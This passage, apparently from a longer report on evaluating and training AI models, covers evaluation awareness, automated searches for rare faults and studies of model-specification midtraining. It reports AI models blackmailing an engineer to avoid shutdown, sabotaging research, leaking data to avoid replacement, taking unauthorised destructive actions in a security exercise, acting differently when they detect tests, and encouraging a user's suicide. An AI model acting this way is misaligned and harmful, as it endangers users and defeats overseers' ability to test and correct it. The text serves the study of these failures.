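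According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. Measuring the effect of awareness directly would help settle this, but cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little idea of the effect's direction or size. Anthropic had tried to measure it in Opus 4.8 by suppressing the internal patterns associated with test awareness. The model then became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse and to deceive. But suppressing one of the meaningless control patterns reduced the model's talk of being tested about as much, so some of the change may have come simply from disturbing the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists in its contents, as a limitation, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

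### Faults on nobody's list

The rule of three and the forecasting method cover only the faults that someone has chosen to test for, as did the tests that missed GPT-4o's flattery. The public list *rare llm behaviours* collects many oddities that a tester would be unlikely to think of. For instance, several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors.

Automated search can find some of these faults before users do. In July 2026, Transluce released a catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six models with public weights, along with over 175,000 annotated transcripts. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of finding these patterns. One uses the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and the other generates and tests a very large number of prompts. Both use a second model to judge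 the answers.

Some of the results are harmless, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash replying in Russian to an English question about the ethics of an overcrowded lifeboat, but others are not. Inkling answered a user's request for a good grout cleaner by recommending baking soda, then made a sexual advance. When a seriously ill user was worried about what his care cost his family, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged him to end his life and, in the same answer, gave him the number of a crisis line.

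A tester with a checklist would very likely have included suicide, and might have asked the model directly about methods. The fault appeared in response to a question about money and caring for relatives. The search found an unexpected question that led to a known category of harm. Someone had first defined that category in a rubric, a series of yes-or-no questions the judge uses to decide what counts.

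The rubric is hard to write because the search exploits any gap in it. An early version for self-harm, for example, classed advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. People therefore reviewed the search results, and a language model revised the rubric until the judge's labels consistently matched the reviewers'.

Chowdhury and colleagues also sampled many answers to estimate how often each pattern of prompts produces its fault, and found rates from about 1% to nearly 100%. To estimate the number of incidents from such a rate, a developer needs to know how many people send such prompts. If one request in a million fits a pattern and 1% of the answers are bad, a service with 10 million requests a day will produce about one bad answer every ten days. If one request in a thousand fits, it will produce 100 a day. Jones and colleagues similarly note that searches in general can find behaviour too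 rare ever to occur in practice and can also miss behaviour by looking in the wrong place.

The two approaches work best together. A developer could use a search to find a fault, write a requirement that excludes it, and then sample real conversations to estimate how common it is. But WeirdChat covers only answers to a single message, and much of what went wrong with Mythos 5 happened during long tasks in which the model took many actions.

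### Whether imperfect tests are good enough

Defenders of testing can argue that imperfect tests are still useful. Crash tests do not reproduce every accident, but they show which cars are safer and catch most serious defects. The Mythos results give this argument some support. According to the *Overview* part of the reader's summary, destructive actions fell from 25% to 0.8% in the two generations leading to Mythos Preview. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to the testers' choice of scenarios. Mythos 5 did far worse than its successor in the sandbox test, and XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the July incident.

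But in June, before release, Anthropic had ranked Mythos 5 ahead of most earlier Claude models. That ranking covers behaviour in general, while the other covers a particular kind of security exercise, so the two do not strictly contradict each other. Still, the June ranking would have misled a customer who wanted an agent for security work.

Rankings are also distorted if some models recognise tests more often than others. The order would stay the same if every model's score were inflated equally. But newer Claude models have tended to show more awareness of being tested, so comparisons between generations may make the newer ones look better than they are.

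Even if tests correctly rank models by how well they behave, the best-behaved model may not pose the least risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as apparently the company's best-aligned model so far, but rates its overall risk as higher than that of earlier models because it is more capable and people let it work more independently. If the rate of destructive actions fell from 25% to 0.8%, about 31-fold, but people gave the model ten times as many tasks and each failure did ten times as much damage, total harm would roughly triple.

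The claim that tests catch most faults is harder to check, because nobody knows how many faults there are. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. Developers could estimate the number of faults in a similar way. If one team finds 40 faults, a second team working independently finds 30, and 20 of these were found by both, the estimated total is 40 × 30/20 = 60. Together the teams have found 50 and missed about 10. But if both teams use similar prompts and similar models as judges, they will tend to find and miss the same faults, and the estimate will be too low.

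A bad result before release is more informative than a good one. If a model breaks out of 39% of sandboxes, it has a fault that its developer must deal with, whether or not the model detected the test. A rate of 3.1% could mean that the fault was repaired, or that the model detected the test and behaved differently. Designers therefore have reason to use tests mainly to reject models and find faults to fix, and to write requirements that still apply after release.

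Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only during that wider use, which the company was monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release is still necessary, but that control should rest mainly on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also keep updating their forecasts from real traffic, which would reduce the problem of tests differing from actual use. The people involved in the early stages of a release bear the risk of whatever the tests missed. These were welfare applicants for Smart Check and Anthropic's own staff for Mythos Preview.

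## Training a model on an explanation of its intended values

Developers can use tests to reject a bad model, but to get a better one, they have to change what the model learns. Many start from a model specification, a written account of the values and conduct they want. It contains rules, default behaviours and guidance on trade-offs between aims, according to Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution are the best-known examples.

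A specification serves the same purpose as the norms and requirements in van de Poel's hierarchy, but developers cannot build a model to it the way a carpenter builds a henhouse to a stated floor area. Instead, they usually fine-tune the model on sample conversations in which the assistant follows the specification. Those conversations may fit several rules besides the intended one, just as the spam filter's training mail fitted both the link rule and the Portuguese rule.

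### Explanations before examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, try to settle this ambiguity by adding a stage to training. They use one language model to write a large, varied set of documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it. Another model, which has finished pretraining, trains on these documents as it did on ordinary text, by predicting the next word, before it trains on sample conversations. It should learn the specification and the reasons for it from the documents, and learn to act accordingly from the conversations.

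In Li and colleagues' demonstration, the sample conversations express tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. A person might have these tastes because they value affordable things or because they favour American culture. The researchers wrote one specification for each explanation and midtrained a copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on each. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability explanation preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the American culture explanation took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

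Midtraining is like choosing the starting weights of the two-weight spam filter, which decided what rule it learned from ambiguous mail.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what a model learned from the cheese data, or simply changed its opinions directly. If T is the strength of the trait after training, they computed

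T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

which is positive if the two kinds of data do more together than their separate effects would add up to. With invented scores of 0.70, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.30, it is 0.15. Of the 12 combinations of model and trait, six gave a clearly positive result, one a marginal result and five no clear effect. In three models, the documents about America produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese data than with it. Midtraining can therefore steer what a model learns from later examples, but it does so unreliably in models of this size.

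### The effect on agentic misalignment

Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own does something unethical to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The specification for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

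| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No added alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Sample conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same conversations | 5% | 7% |

The percentages are average rates of misconduct. Baines and colleagues tested the released models and got similar results, so the improvement does not depend on one team's measurements. But the advantage over fine-tuning alone can shrink as the number of sample conversations grows. When Li and colleagues used as many as 80,000, Qwen3 reached nearly zero misconduct without the documents.

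The tests differed in form from the sample conversations, which were single exchanges without tools, but they were close to the specification in subject. A document about why a model should accept its own replacement addresses the same temptation that the test presents. The result therefore does not show that the same training would prevent other faults, such as flattery or unfair treatment of job applicants.

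Li and colleagues then compared three specifications with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, as long as the second, added detailed subrules instead. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations worked better against a fault in which the model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. Designers therefore have a practical reason to explain the value behind a requirement, because a model that has learned the purpose of a rule seems less likely to use the rule to defeat that purpose.

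One objection is that a model may learn to play along with a specification instead of adopting it. In the forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a reader argued that a model should learn the specification before it has any concept of itself. The researchers replied that midtraining normally comes before the model learns that it is an assistant. But they had reversed this order in the misconduct tests to see whether the method could improve existing assistants.

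Another essay, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, warns that capable models may recognise such documents as fabricated and come to mistrust the people who made them. A comment on the essay proposes telling the model that the stories are synthetic, and cites a finding that the stated reliability of a document's source made little difference to what models learned. That finding comes from current models and may not hold for the more perceptive ones the essay describes.

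### Where Claude's misconduct came from

Anthropic pursued this research partly because its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in staged scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes in *Teaching Claude Why*: safety training that rewarded the wrong conduct, a side effect of other training, and gaps in safety training that let the model fall back on habits from pretraining. They think the third was largely responsible. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chats without tools, and the model may have treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI.

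In a test that supports this account, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were tied partly to the character of Claude. The rate was still high when the AI was called Claude.

Their other evidence is weaker. Better safety data reduced the misconduct, but this does not establish what caused the misconduct, since extra safety training could also suppress a habit that other training had encouraged. Behaviour also improved during reinforcement learning, but those runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they could not reveal a fault caused by training in programming or business. Anthropic later traced some dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 to business training.

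OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, gives a further reason to doubt that stories about AI have a lasting effect. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs behave well, and another on scenarios in which they behave badly. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to these scenarios. After both were trained to reason, they behaved about equally well in most chat tests, and in tests of agents neither differed clearly from a copy that had not been trained on the scenarios.

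This does not directly refute Anthropic's approach, because OpenAI's documents were stories about AIs rather than explanations of a specification. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, whereas Li and colleagues found that documents work best when combined with such training.

### Which training data generalised best

Kutasov and colleagues compared several additions to the training of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and averaged the three rates.

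| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that discuss ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed the model resisting almost the same temptation as in the tests. Adding the reasons for good conduct helped far more than showing the conduct alone. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of lookalike scenarios and used about a twenty-eighth as much text. It did so even though the user had the dilemma in the advice conversations and the model only gave advice.

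Kutasov and colleagues also used a broader automated assessment of misconduct that did not resemble the training data. The model trained on advice had the best overall result, while training on the lookalike scenarios had not improved behaviour on this kind of held-out test. A developer who trains on copies of a test can therefore leave a fault in place and lose the ability to detect it. This happened to OpenAI when it used thumbs-up ratings both to train GPT-4o and to judge it.

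Training on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. This record is less informative than it looks because Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios similar to the evaluation's, and later models may have read about the published scenario during pretraining or may suspect a test. The experiments on Sonnet 4 avoided the pretraining problem by using a model pretrained before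 the scenario was published.

Kutasov and colleagues say that the result does not guarantee safety in other situations, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. Opus 4.7 is an example, since Anthropic had used these methods on every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards. In the cybersecurity exercise of July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations over 122 runs with several models, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stresses the conditions of the test, which explain how the model could do harm but not why it did.

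### How training on one value changes others

A specification lists many values, and training on one can change a model's regard for another. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied this with 66 values from Claude's constitution. They fine-tuned four open models on single values and tested them in scenarios where two values required different actions. If a model's support for some other value is a before the training and a′ afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1, the effect is

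G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if support rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls

Suppose training a model to be empathetic changes its support for honesty from 0.6 to 0.3. G is then −0.5, because the model has lost half its support for honesty. If support had instead risen to 0.8, G would be +0.5, because the model would have made half of the possible improvement.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values predicted almost nothing, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods compared the model's activations when it acted on each value, and reached 0.45. No similarity measure could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while the effects of two values on each other can differ. A design team that compares definitions will therefore learn very little about which values will interfere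 with each other in training. For example, Liu and colleagues cite a finding that models trained to be warmer also became more likely to promote conspiracy theories, which would be hard to predict from the definition of warmth.

They also trained a small Qwen model on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted an answer that violated those values into a conversation, as though the model had given it, and checked whether the model returned to its values. The model recovered better when the values in its set had similar activations, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions again predicted little.

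This could help a developer find weak points in a specification, but it is a poor guide to what the specification should contain. A hospital needs its assistant to respect both privacy and patient safety, even if a model represents them very differently. The developer could add training on cases where the two conflict, but could not reasonably drop either one to make the set of values more coherent.

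### Stating a value and acting on it

Baines and colleagues built an imaginary world to separate what a model endorses from what it does. In this world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. Under the Charter, a set of rules with an egalitarian purpose, the dispatcher chooses a qualified crew that has had fewer voyages that year. Under the rival rule, Coin, it chooses the cheapest crew.

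The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the Charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both rules selected the same crew. When the rules later disagreed, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. But when they replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the Charter's choice, the figure fell to 13%.

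The two versions were almost indistinguishable in conversation. Both knew the Charter and said they preferred following rules to making a profit. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the Charter in its reasoning but then chose the cheapest crew. Such a model does not embody fairness in van de Poel's sense, even if it explains the idea well, and a developer who only interviewed it would not discover this.

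The reversal is not so strange, because once a few examples separate the two rules, Coin fits all the fine-tuning data and the Charter fits only 98%. Given enough training, even a few messages with a link and no Portuguese would likewise move the spam filter's weights towards the link rule from any starting point. Midtraining can determine which rule a model learns when both fit the data equally well, but here it could not overcome examples that favoured the other rule. Real training data are likely to contain such contrary evidence, such as the rewards for flattery in GPT-4o's training.

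The documents gave more protection in the replacement scenario from Li and colleagues' study. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the fine-tuning answers, misconduct in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% in a model that had not seen the documents. With 20% reversed, misconduct reached 67%, and the model no longer did better than the original.

A specification is most useful for situations that nobody can demonstrate, and the results there were also mixed. Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five of the Charter's seven clauses in fine-tuning. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone applying them. In another experiment, the documents covered eight rules for an invented programming language, but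 fine-tuning GLM on four of them cut its use of the other four from 75% to 50%.

Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their settings are simple, that they ran most experiments only once, and that leading companies may have better methods. But developers of commercial models have seen a similar gap. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that early midtrained versions of Gemini 3 Flash could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. After weeks of failed attempts, later versions improved on most of the safety tests.

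Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude models which recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this difference persisted even in Opus 4.5. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more general "knowing-doing gap", in which models can predict an opponent's next move in a game and still fail to adapt to it.

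### Conflicts between values, and who settles them

Baines and colleagues varied how much more the Charter's crew charged than the cheapest one. The model with unambiguous training kept choosing the Charter's crew as the price difference grew, while the model with 2% contrary examples chose it less and less often. In Umbrello and van de Poel's scheme, the first treated fairness as a limit and the second treated it as a target to trade against money. Both models were trained on the same documents, which never mentioned cost as a reason for choosing a crew.

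Specifications can say how to resolve conflicts between traits. Google DeepMind had its best results with a document that explained how to trade traits off and when not to follow them, though it did not test the effect of this guidance separately. Without such guidance, a model may learn to show a trait in every situation. In one early attempt to teach appropriate initiative, every training example showed the model asking the user to clarify a vague request, and the model learned to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

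Someone must also decide which values to include and which should give way. Liu and colleagues write that leading companies largely settle these questions through internal philosophical discussion, and Li and colleagues want experiments to play a larger part. Experiments can show which specification a model follows most reliably, but the same procedure made one dispatcher fair and another profit-seeking, with success rates of 90% and 92%. Such results cannot show whether an AI ought to feel calm about its own replacement, or how much the people waiting for work value fairness. Value sensitive design would involve asking the people affected, which none of these studies does.

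Even the company that writes a specification does not fully control how a model interprets it. To produce the advice data, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. They chose Sonnet 4 over the larger Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they were trying to remove, though Sonnet 4 had also blackmailed people in tests. The new model therefore learned the constitution largely through Sonnet 4's interpretation of it.
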